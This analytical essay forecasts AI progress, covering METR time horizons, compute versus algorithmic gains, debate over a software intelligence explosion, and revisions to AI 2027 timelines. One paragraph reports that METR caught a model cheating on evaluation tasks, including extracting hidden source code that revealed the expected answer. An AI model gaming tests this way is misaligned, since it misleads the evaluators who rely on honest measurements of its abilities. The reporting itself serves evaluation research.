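The 2026 results therefore count against the exact ratio between compute and capability that the forecast used. They don't show what happens when compute growth slows, because it has not yet slowed at these companies, but they do change how much a slowdown would matter. The table shows how long it would take to go from week-long tasks (40 hours) in November 2026 to month-long tasks (167 hours) at different rates of progress.

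| Growth in time horizon | Doubling time | Time needed | Month-long tasks arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest trend | 3.6 months | 7 months | Mid-2027 |
| Half as fast | 7.2 months | 15 months | Early 2028 |
| A quarter as fast | 14.4 months | 30 months | Spring 2029 |

Halving the current rate of progress would only return it to about its 2019 to 2025 pace. OpenAI's 2025 plan implied that growth in compute would slow in 2028. If it does, and the latest trend holds until then, AI will be able to do month-long tasks before the slowdown.

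### How reliable are long time horizons?

These dates assume that METR can measure long tasks accurately, which is difficult. In May 2026 METR warned that its estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. The January version of its test had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. METR's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a plausible range of 5.3 to 66 hours. The November update added longer tasks, but METR had to estimate how long people would take on these too.

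Some models also cheat on tests. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR scored such attempts, so a scoring decision can make a model appear more or less capable.

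The growth rate of METR's time horizon is more reliable than any single estimate of the horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete tasks. This changed the estimated doubling time by less than 10%, but a consistent error in the human times could make individual horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3. At the current pace, an error that large would shift the date of a milestone by only about four months.

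But a steadily doubling time horizon doesn't necessarily mean steady progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI. Raising the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This weakens the argument that steady growth in the time horizon means γ must have been constant. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises more evenly with task length, so the problem may be smaller for recent models.

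Real work is harder for AI than METR's test tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with internal data from OpenAI and Google on the length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time. The extrapolated lengths are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. If the gap stayed at 33-fold, real work would trail the extrapolations by about five doublings, or 18 months at the latest doubling rate, but Naam finds that the gap is widening.

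METR's update suggests a similar weakness in work that requires judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. The 3.6-month doubling time is therefore good evidence about programming tasks with checkable answers, but much weaker evidence about research as a whole.

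### If researchers are the constraint

Whitfill and colleagues leave researchers out of their main equation because they assume that experiments limit progress. They also tried a version that includes human researchers, using earlier estimates for OpenAI and assuming that its staff grows 1.6-fold a year. In this version, halving compute growth slows the time horizon's growth by about 45% rather than 50%. In the earlier example, going from eight-hour to 167-hour tasks would take 56 months instead of 61.

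The difference is small because staff numbers grow slowly, but AI could increase the amount of research work much faster. With the same estimates, if compute growth fell from fourfold to twofold a year, research work would have to grow nearly sevenfold a year to keep the time horizon growing at its old rate. This version assumes that extra work can partly replace experiments, however scarce they become.

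Evidence from Anthropic suggests that research work does affect how fast capability grows. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal company data. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), METR found that capability had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year before, probably mostly because AI was doing research work. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives a plausible range of about 1.3-fold to threefold for the speed-up.

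Outsiders can't properly check the finding because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. But if the finding is right, inputs other than compute also matter, and the equation that leaves out researchers overstates how closely capability follows compute.

### How quickly do algorithms improve?

Better algorithms can offset slower growth in compute only if they improve quickly and work well without ever-larger training runs. Estimates of how fast algorithms improve differ widely, partly because some cover only pre-training, while others also include everything developers do to a model afterwards.

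Whitfill and colleagues used the usual method of attributing to algorithms any progress that compute can't explain. Suppose the time horizon grows 3.3-fold a year. With a slope of 0.45, training compute would have to grow almost 14-fold a year to produce this growth by itself. If compute grows only fourfold, algorithms must account for the remaining factor of about 3.4. Using the actual data, Whitfill and colleagues estimated this factor at 3.5, with a 95% confidence interval from about two to 37.

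Cunningham and colleagues list several other estimates, including one by Gundlach and colleagues (2025) that separates small training runs from frontier ones and one by Ho (2026) that covers all stages of training.

| Estimate | Stages of training covered | Gain per year | Gain over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, small scale | Pre-training | 1.5-fold | 8-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues, frontier scale | Pre-training | 2.5-fold | 98-fold |
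| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Pre-training | 3-fold | 243-fold |
| Whitfill and colleagues | All | 3.5-fold | 525-fold |
| Ho (2026) | All | 10-fold | 100,000-fold |

The differences grow very large over five years. They are also hard to resolve, because since 2024 leading companies have published little about the compute used to train their models. If a company used more compute than outsiders think, the usual method overestimates how much of the progress came from its algorithms.

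### Algorithms that need large training runs

If algorithms have improved faster at frontier scale than at small scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found, some of the gains depend on having large amounts of compute. Treating those gains as independent of compute would then overstate how much algorithmic progress could add to capability if compute stopped growing.

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case. The usual formula for capability is A × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. They replace it with:

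capability = min(A, T) × T

The smaller of A and T limits how much the algorithms help. If both start at 100, capability is 10,000.

| | Compute stays at 100 | Compute rises to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms stay at 100 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Algorithms rise to 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

If the benefit of better algorithms depended entirely on scale, algorithms that are ten times better would add nothing without more compute. If compute also grew tenfold, they would make capability ten times higher than it would otherwise be. Real algorithms are unlikely to depend on scale this much, since Gundlach and colleagues still found some progress in small training runs.

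Scale dependence makes a compute slowdown more serious. In the extreme case, once the algorithms are good enough, capability grows with the square of compute. Halving the growth rate of compute then halves the growth rate of capability, as in Whitfill and colleagues' theory, but here the reason is that the company lacks the compute to benefit from better algorithms, so extra researchers, human or artificial, can't compensate by finding them.

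Cunningham and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that this would last. Developers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected to keep getting more compute. They had little reason to look for methods suited to a long shortage. If compute stopped growing, they could concentrate on getting more from small training runs, as university laboratories already do. Past data can't show how well that would work at the frontier.

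Anthropic's recent acceleration doesn't settle the matter either. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks it rules out the view that a lack of compute already prevents extra research work from helping much. Davidson also treats METR's statement that it foresaw no bottlenecks as evidence against strong scale dependence. But Anthropic's compute was still growing rapidly at the time, so its researchers could test new algorithms in ever-larger training runs. A company whose compute had stopped growing could not do that.

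## Can AI research speed up without more compute?

Some researchers think that once AI does AI research, better algorithms alone could keep progress accelerating on a fixed stock of chips, a scenario known as a software intelligence explosion. If it is possible, slower growth in compute late in the decade might not slow AI progress much.

The main objection is that a company with a million AI researchers could still have too few chips to test their ideas. The dispute is therefore mainly about how far extra thinking can replace experiments.

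### When labour can replace experiments

Research labour here means the work of choosing ideas, designing experiments and writing code, whether people or AI systems do it. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily this labour can replace experimental compute. Economists often use this formula, here with equal weight on the two inputs:

output = (½ × compute^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ × labour^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

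If σ is 2, the formula simplifies to (½√compute + ½√labour)². If σ is 0.5, it becomes 2 / (1/compute + 1/labour). The table shows how research output changes as labour grows and compute stays at 1.

| Research labour | Output if σ = 2 | Output if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 30 | 1.98 |
| 10,000 | 2,550 | 2.00 |

In the first case, 100 times the labour makes research 30 times as productive with no new chips. In the second, output can at most double, however many AI researchers the company adds.

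With a fixed supply of compute, extra labour can raise output without limit if the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is above one, but compute caps output if the elasticity is below one.

Even without a ceiling, progress accelerates only if research effort grows faster than new ideas become harder to find. With a ceiling, it accelerates only if ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible because human researchers could then have set off an intelligence explosion without help from AI (*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, 2025).

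### Two opposite results from the same data

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and for each they estimated the number of staff, their average pay, the amount of research compute and its rental price.

Their method relies on how companies respond to prices. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over the period. If compute and labour can easily replace each other, companies should have shifted strongly towards compute:

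ln(research compute / staff) = constant + σ × ln(wage / price of compute)

This gave an elasticity of 2.58, meaning that when wages doubled relative to the price of compute, companies used about six times as much compute per employee. If this estimate is right, a shortage of chips wouldn't prevent a software intelligence explosion.

The second version assumes that researchers need experiments nearly as large as the biggest training runs. If a company's research compute and its training runs both grow tenfold, it can run no more of these experiments. Each experiment also becomes more expensive, because training runs have grown faster than the price of compute has fallen. Under this assumption, the estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour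 is almost useless without more experiments.

| Data used | Elasticity with compute | Elasticity with frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu say these checks give similar results. But the 0.89 in the last row is slightly below one, so even the first version doesn't always rule out a ceiling.

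The data can't show which version is right. Companies don't publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption fixes the number of frontier experiments a company can run, which is what the second version is supposed to be about. It also puts the same estimate of training compute on both sides of the equation, which helps explain why the second version fits the data so closely.

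The first version has a different problem. Companies bought more compute partly because larger models worked better, and they might have done so even if prices hadn't changed. Whitfill and Wu also point out that if the first version were correct, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't change the answer, but doing so changes the answer completely. That counts against the first version, though the second relies on weaker data.

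### Could smaller experiments be enough?

Tom Davidson argues that the compute objection is weaker than it looks in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note. Critics had borrowed elasticities from other industries, where labour and equipment usually replace each other poorly. With equal weights, each elasticity below one implies a maximum speed for research on fixed compute:

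maximum speed-up = 2^(σ/(1−σ))

| Elasticity | Maximum speed-up |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.71 (about the figure for US manufacturing) | 6 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.87 | 102 times |
| 1 | No maximum |

Davidson finds a maximum speed-up below tenfold implausible. Unlimited numbers of superintelligent researchers could design better experiments, stop failing ones early, learn from smaller ones and make every part of the training process more efficient. A washing machine factory has few comparable options. Economists' estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, whereas AI researchers could be smarter and faster as well as more numerous. In a survey Davidson cites, eight AI researchers guessed that progress would be about six times as fast if all of a company's researchers were as good as its best one rather than its typical one.

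Better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so if training becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. Critics can reply that only experiments near the frontier matter, and that these need more and more compute. Davidson answers that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips over the past decade, which reduced the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run. Algorithmic progress hasn't slowed as a result, he argues.

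Leading companies have taken a growing share of the world's chips, which weakens that answer. The number of large experiments each of them can run may have fallen much less than the worldwide number, or not at all.

The speed limits also assume that labour and compute have equal weight. If companies divide their spending efficiently, each input's weight should match its share of the cost. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about a third of the cost of developing models went to researchers' pay. If compute accounts for the other two thirds, the maximum speed-up falls from 6 to about 2.8 at the manufacturing elasticity, and from 32 to about 8 at an elasticity of 0.83.

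Davidson thinks the elasticity is most likely between 0.83 and 1, so compute would become a serious bottleneck only late in an explosion. He gives a 10% to 40% chance that, on fixed hardware, better software could have the same effect within a year as at least 100,000 times more training compute. But where the elasticity falls within his range matters fairly early. If labour and compute have equal weights, 1,000 times as much labour makes research about 10 times as fast at an elasticity of 0.83 and 32 times as fast at 1.

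### Can AI choose better experiments?

More recent evidence supports one part of Davidson's argument, that good researchers can get more from the same chips. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI models choose experiments and interpret the results, using eight research problems such as selecting training data or making a model resist attacks. The model under test proposed experiments, and a separate AI agent coded and ran them, so the test didn't depend on the first model's programming skill. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one H100 chip.

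Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 experts, who worked with the same coding agent, and compared each model with the best expert attempt on each problem. If an expert needed 40 hours of computing to reach a score and a model needed 20, the model was twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient overall (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) and cost about a thirtieth as much per attempt as the experts. The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

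The models' final scores, relative to the experts', rose much more slowly, doubling about every 14.6 months with no acceleration. Models are therefore quickly getting better at matching an expert's result with less compute, but their ability to exceed that result has not jumped in the same way.

The test also favours AI because its problems give quick feedback and a program can calculate the scores. And it can't show whether the results of small experiments hold in frontier training. If an idea works on one chip but fails at full scale, choosing small experiments well won't remove the need for large ones. The same uncertainty separates Whitfill and Wu's two results.

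### How strong is the feedback loop?

Cunningham and colleagues study the whole feedback loop instead of trying to settle how labour and compute combine. Better algorithms raise AI capability, more capable AI increases effective research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. Progress on fixed compute and human labour accelerates if the product of three elasticities is greater than one:

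return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to algorithms > 1

An elasticity in this formula is the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that both had been growing about threefold a year, which gives a return of 1.

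They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. To use the formula, they treat capability as growing exponentially with the index. They estimate capability's response to algorithms at about 6.5, which means that tripling the efficiency of algorithms raises the index by about seven points.

The middle elasticity is the hardest to measure, so Cunningham and colleagues calculated how large it would have to be. If the other two are 1 and 6.5, it must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Each extra point on the index would then have to raise research productivity by more than about 15%.

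Suppose researchers triple the efficiency of their algorithms. New ideas would then be harder to find, so another tripling in the same time would take three times the research effort. The seven-point rise in capability provides that increase if each point adds about 15% to research effort. If each point adds only 9%, research effort rises about 1.9-fold and the next tripling takes longer.

The 9% figure is Cunningham and colleagues' rough estimate for the period since early 2025. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its first coding agent in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than that model. Anthropic's engineers later reported that AI had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded.

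Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overestimated the gain. A twofold gain, the top of the range in a METR survey of technical workers, would average only about 4% per point over 16 points. But an average can hide a recent increase, and they think the effect of each point is growing. METR's later finding that capability at Anthropic had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 is consistent with that.

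The 15% threshold is just as uncertain, because it depends heavily on the return to research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists earlier estimates of that return, which range from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models.

| Return to research | Productivity gain needed per index point |
|---|---|
| 0.83 | 19% |
| 1 | 15% |
| 1.89 | 8% |

With the highest return, the estimated 9% would already be enough for progress to accelerate. The calculation is therefore weak evidence that AI progress had not become self-sustaining by September 2026, and it is of little use for estimating how soon that could happen.

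Acceleration also might not continue after the threshold is passed. If experiments are hard to replace, each further gain in AI's research ability adds less to progress, and the middle elasticity falls. Growing revenue could prevent this by paying for more chips, but progress would then depend on more compute.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

In Cunningham and colleagues' model, the feedback loop requires only the narrow capabilities that help improve algorithms. Research could therefore accelerate while broad capabilities, such as managing a building site or treating patients, improved slowly.

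But narrow capabilities may not be enough to keep research accelerating. AI might quickly find the remaining efficiency gains in existing training methods and then need a new approach that it can't invent. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a method that lets models learn efficiently in unfamiliar situations. They add that a system optimising for benchmarks could instead find such a method by itself, which would turn narrow progress into broad progress.

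Some evidence suggests that AI can already do more in research than write code. In a study by Anthropic that Cunningham and colleagues cite, Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. This fits the TasteVal results, although both tests cover decisions within existing research projects rather than the ability to invent new approaches.

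### More tasks and more AI labour

Economic models often treat many weak researchers as equivalent to a few excellent ones. Tadepalli objects that no number of first-year computer science students could replace Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He therefore distinguishes AI's capability, the share of research tasks it can do, from its efficiency, the amount of work it does on those tasks with a given amount of compute.

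A software intelligence explosion requires both to improve fast enough. The table below shows output under his formula, with an elasticity of 0.61 between research tasks, relative to an output of 1 for human researchers working alone.

| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour 10 times human labour | AI labour 1,000 times human labour |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.3 | 5.8 |
| 90% | 11 | 207 |

Increasing both the share of tasks AI can do and the amount of AI labour raises output far more than increasing either one alone. If AI can do only half the tasks, 100 times more AI labour adds little, because people still have to do the other half. If AI can do 90% of the tasks but supplies only ten times as much labour as the human staff, the company has too little labour to benefit fully from the wider range of tasks.

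Tadepalli estimated how quickly AI takes over research tasks by combining METR's time horizons with data on how long tasks take people. By this estimate, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. He counted only the 46% of growth in time horizons that an earlier study had attributed to better software, since the rest came from more compute. He measured efficiency mainly with estimates of how quickly the compute needed for a fixed level of performance is falling.

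Each kind of progress needs a return above 1 to sustain an explosion. His central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. A return of 1.07 means that each doubling of cumulative research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely above the factor of 2 needed to keep progress from slowing.

Both estimates are very uncertain. When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from plausible ranges, both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of cases, though he warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. The return on efficiency was the lower of the two in 80% of cases. Knowing efficiency's true growth rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs would.

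A more important limit for the compute objection is that the model includes only the inference compute that runs AI researchers, not the compute used for experiments. The 49% is therefore how often AI labour could sustain an explosion if companies always had enough compute for experiments. The share would be lower if they ran short.

### What AI companies' behaviour suggests

OpenAI used about 90% of its 2024 research compute for work other than final training runs, which suggests that it values experiments highly. But a company with plenty of chips has less reason to learn to work with fewer, so heavy use doesn't prove that each experiment was necessary.

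OpenAI now also uses far more of its research compute for AI labour. The share used for internal coding inference grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026, so it must have started at 1% or less. If it started at 0.2%, for example, it reached 20%, making a fifth of the research compute unavailable for experiments.

A company limited only by how many experiments it could run would have little reason to make this change. OpenAI apparently expected extra AI labour to help its research more than the experiments those chips could otherwise have run, which is some evidence against an elasticity close to zero. The change also shows that AI labour uses compute. On fixed hardware, running more AI researchers leaves fewer chips for testing their ideas, unless better algorithms reduce the compute each researcher needs.

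Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole, although AI was automating some parts of it. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reported that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google attributed Argon's unusually high score to more compute and investment in its organisation.

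Six weeks later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). According to Faisal's *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (2026), this help included designing models, generating training data and finding faults. Google had released four versions of Gemini 4 between 13 October and 18 November. Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process could run without people.

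The two accounts could both be true, because AI can do a large share of the work on each model without speeding up overall progress, particularly if the rest still has to wait for people or experiments. Four releases in five weeks also don't show that the best models are improving faster, since the versions differed in how they balanced speed against depth. The October report is better evidence about the pace of research because it assessed that question directly, but the pace may have changed since then.

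### How a company could test this

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies give randomly chosen research teams more labour or more experimental compute and compare their progress. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

Doubling the number of researchers might reveal very little about the elasticity, though. In the formula at the start of this section, it raises output by 46% if the elasticity is 2 and by 33% if it is 0.5. Managers can't be expected to estimate output accurately enough to tell these apart, and research is too unpredictable for a small trial to detect the difference. With ten times as many researchers, output would rise 4.3-fold if the elasticity is 2 and 1.8-fold if it is 0.5.

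Companies could run a trial that gives many teams ten times as much AI labour, though few could hire enough people to do the same with human researchers. A useful trial would hold each team's experimental compute fixed and continue until the team had tested its best ideas at close to frontier scale. If the teams with more AI labour still made much faster progress, a shortage of chips would be a much weaker reason to expect AI research to slow down.

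## How do forecasts treat these limits?

Anyone who forecasts AI progress has to make assumptions about compute, data and adoption, even where the evidence is unsettled. These assumptions can move a predicted date by years.

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) estimated how long it would take to go from AI that could readily do 20% of the world's cognitive work, measured by economic value, to AI that could do all of it. The transition took about three years in the median simulation, less than 10 months in a tenth of simulations, and more than 12 years in another tenth.

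Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models the whole economy. In the model, investment in AI automates work, automation raises output, and part of the extra output pays for more AI.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which a fictional company, OpenBrain, automates its research and builds superintelligence by the end of 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their median dates were somewhat later. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) estimates how much computing power the scenario would need. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, published a new forecasting model (*AI Futures Model*, 2025).

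### How much compute there will be

Davidson measures progress by the "effective compute" in the largest training run:

effective compute = quality of algorithms × computing power per dollar × dollars spent

Davidson's best guess is that AI able to do all cognitive work would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of it, though he finds anything from ten to 100 million times plausible. Without help from AI, effective compute would grow about fivefold a year at first, while companies could keep raising the share of the world's chips used for a single training run. Once that share stopped rising, growth would slow to about 2.5-fold a year.

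If the share can rise tenfold, the other inputs have to supply the remaining factor of 1,000:

years = log(1,000) / log(2.5) ≈ 7.5

If the share can't rise at all, they have to supply the full 10,000, which takes ten years. Davidson's full model includes more bottlenecks. With best-guess settings, it gives about 12 years without help from AI and five years with it.

GATE assumes a planner who knows in advance how valuable AI will be and invests accordingly. The model limits how quickly chip factories and data centres can be built by making rapid expansion expensive. But the planner doesn't have to convince lenders, which some real companies were struggling to do by late 2026. With the default settings, the model's world economy grows 23% in 2027, according to the podcast *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*. Epoch AI warns that the model's outputs depend on its assumptions and are not Epoch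 AI's own forecasts. Users can make the planner uncertain about AI's abilities, which should slow investment and automation.

Dean started from the supply chain and expected shortages of packaging and memory to limit growth in chip production to 1.65-fold a year. Because chips would also become more efficient, the world's total AI computing power would grow 2.25-fold a year. The leading company's computing power would grow 3.4-fold a year, because its share of the total would also rise.

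This forecast has been close so far, though slightly low. Dean expected the world to have 18 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, and chipmakers had sold about 20 million. For the end of 2026 Dean expected 40 million, but 2.6-fold growth would bring the total to about 52 million. Packaging and memory did become the main shortages in chip production. Dean also expected the leading company to use about 10 gigawatts by December 2027, and Epoch AI reports that OpenAI forecasts a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts that year.

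Dean expected a shortage of silicon wafers to slow growth in chip production to about 25% a year after 2027. In the story, superintelligence arrives before that happens.

The AI Futures Model assumes that the leading company's compute and staff will grow more slowly, and treats the compute used for experiments as a separate limit. The table compares the effect of tighter limits in several forecasts. A "superhuman coder" is an AI that can do all of a leading company's programming, much faster than its best engineers.

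| Forecast | Tighter assumption | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson's simple calculation | One training run can't take a larger share of the world's chips | Takeoff lasts 10 years instead of 7.5 |
| AI Futures Model | The leading company's compute and staff grow more slowly | Superhuman coder arrives about 1 year later |
| AI Futures Model | Research also requires compute for experiments | Superhuman coder arrives about 1 year later |
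| Whitfill and colleagues | Growth in OpenAI's compute slows after 2028 | AI completes month-long tasks about 4 years later |

In all of these forecasts, a tighter limit on compute delays the milestone by a few years but doesn't rule it out. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, and predicts that AI will do more than 99% of AI research by late 2032. That result assumes compute keeps growing at its current rate, so it doesn't show what a slowdown would do.

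### Research or customers

Dean's forecast depends on the leading company moving much of its compute from customers to research:

| Use of the leading company's compute | 2024 | Late 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 20% |
| Generating synthetic data | 20% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 35% |
| Running AI researchers | 1% | 6% |
| Serving customers | 33% | 13% |
| Monitoring | 2% | 4% |

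The company also delays releasing its best models because they are so useful for its own research. Customers still get more than 20 times as much compute as in 2024, because the company's total compute grows 60-fold.

Only 6% of the compute runs AI researchers, because Dean expects the company to have plenty of AI labour but too little compute for its experiments. The share going to experiments therefore rises almost ninefold. Total compute also grows, so the company ends up with 525 times as much compute for experiments.

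That increase may be unrealistic. Denain and Wu's breakdown of OpenAI's 2024 spending suggests that experiments already used much more than 4% of the total. If they used 20%, raising their share to 35% would give the company only 105 times as much experimental compute. A shortage of compute for experiments would then slow OpenBrain's research more than it does in the story.

In Davidson's model, experiments can also limit research, but compute for running finished models is rarely scarce. In GATE, the planner divides compute between training, which increases the range of tasks AI can do, and inference, which increases the number of "digital workers" doing them.

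### Data and adoption

Neither Davidson's model nor GATE includes data as an input. Davidson expected real takeoff to be about 30% slower than the simulations, partly because of data gathering and partly because of delays in putting AI to use. In Dean's forecast, the company mostly makes up for a shortage of data with more compute, using over a fifth of its compute to generate synthetic data. The AI Futures Model assumes data improve in step with algorithms. Its co-author Eli Lifland moved a personal median for full coding automation from late 2030 to mid-2032 to allow for data shortages and mistakes in the model.

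Adoption has even less effect on these forecasts. Davidson counts a task as one that AI "could readily" automate if organisations would profit from the change and could adapt within a year by making it a priority, whether or not they actually do. Davidson expects AI's effects on the world to come later than the capability, though perhaps suddenly once AI is much more capable than people.

GATE links automation directly to economic output, and its main delays come from building up capital rather than reorganising firms. This helps explain how it can produce 23% growth so early. Narayanan and Kapoor, by contrast, expect diffusion to take decades. Even if every firm adopted AI immediately, there might not be enough chips for all of them.

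### How many copies could the chips run?

In Dean's forecast, the leading company has an AI in early 2027 that programs better than any person. The company uses 6% of its compute, or about 4,000 specialised chips, to run copies of this AI for its own research. The chips are hypothetical, and Dean assumes that AI helps to design them. Each can read 720 terabytes per second from memory.

Dean's figures work out if four chips share one set of the model's parameters and run 300 copies together:

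- The 10 trillion parameters take up 5 terabytes, at half a byte each.
- Each copy stores 25 gigabytes of results for the 20,000 tokens it is working on, which makes 7.5 terabytes for 300 copies.
- The four chips can read 2,880 terabytes per second, and they have to read all 12.5 terabytes for each new token.

speed of each copy = 2,880 / 12.5 ≈ 230 tokens per second

The company has enough chips for 1,000 such groups, or 300,000 copies. Dean assumes that people think at about ten words a second, which makes each copy 17 times as fast as a person. Copies can also work 168 hours a week instead of 40. If speed translates fully into useful work, they can do the work of 22 million full-time programmers, far more than any AI company employs.

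Customers would have less capacity to share. In the same months, the company uses 20% of its compute to serve them, enough for about a million copies. But agent sessions often reach 100,000 tokens, and at that length each copy stores five times as much data. The chips then have to read 42.5 terabytes for each new token, which cuts the speed to 68 tokens per second. At that speed, a million copies can do the work of about 21 million people. The world has 30 million software engineers, so matching their work alone would take more than all of this capacity.

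The number could be lower still. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* explains that a company can serve fewer copies of a new model at once if each request needs a lot of compute. If each task took ten times as many tokens, the million copies would do the work of only about 2 million people. But competitors with similar models would add their own chips.

Dean expects 600,000 copies to be used for research by the end of 2027 (the forecast's summary gives about a million), each running at 430 tokens per second. Total output would grow 3.7-fold in nine months, or 5.8-fold a year, because the company would have more chips and a smaller, more efficient model.

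Suppose that a billion people each wanted one full-time AI worker. Starting from 21 million and growing 5.8-fold a year, the company would need:

years = ln(1,000 / 21) / ln(5.8) ≈ 2.2

If the model became no more efficient and capacity grew only 2.25-fold a year, it would take almost five years to have enough chips for everyone to use the model. AI could therefore transform research inside a company years before it became widely available.

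Davidson expected far more copies, about 10 trillion, mainly because of a much higher estimate of the compute needed for training. The best guess was 1e36 FLOP to train human-level AI with the algorithms of 2020, and 1e16 FLOP per second to run each copy. If training took about four months, or 10 million seconds, the same chips could then run:

copies = 1e36 / (1e7 × 1e16) = 1e13

If training took 1e28 FLOP and each copy needed the same compute to run, the chips could run just 100,000 copies. Davidson notes that if training took less compute than this, there might be too few copies to speed up research significantly. Lower training requirements would probably bring human-level AI sooner, but its developer could run fewer copies at first.

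### How the authors of *AI 2027* changed their dates

The AI Futures Model initially made the scenario look too fast. With median settings, it predicted a superhuman coder in December 2031, three to five years later than the previous model. The previous model had overestimated the help from early AI researchers, partly because it didn't properly account for new ideas becoming harder to find. Correcting this delayed the predicted date by about two years. Slower growth in compute and staff, together with the limit on experiments, delayed it by about the same amount.

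*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that progress on measurable predictions had been about 65% as fast as in the AI 2027 scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised the estimate to about 75%. At 65%, the scenario's takeoff would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, but they expected slower growth in training compute and staff to delay it further unless AI sped up research enough to compensate.

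Their forecasts then began to move earlier. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved their forecasts slightly earlier again and added AI companies' revenue and the speed-up in programmers' work as evidence.

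The largest change came in November, after METR found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI's contribution alone had made progress about 1.7 times as fast. They now expect AI to be able to replace all of a company's human researchers in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

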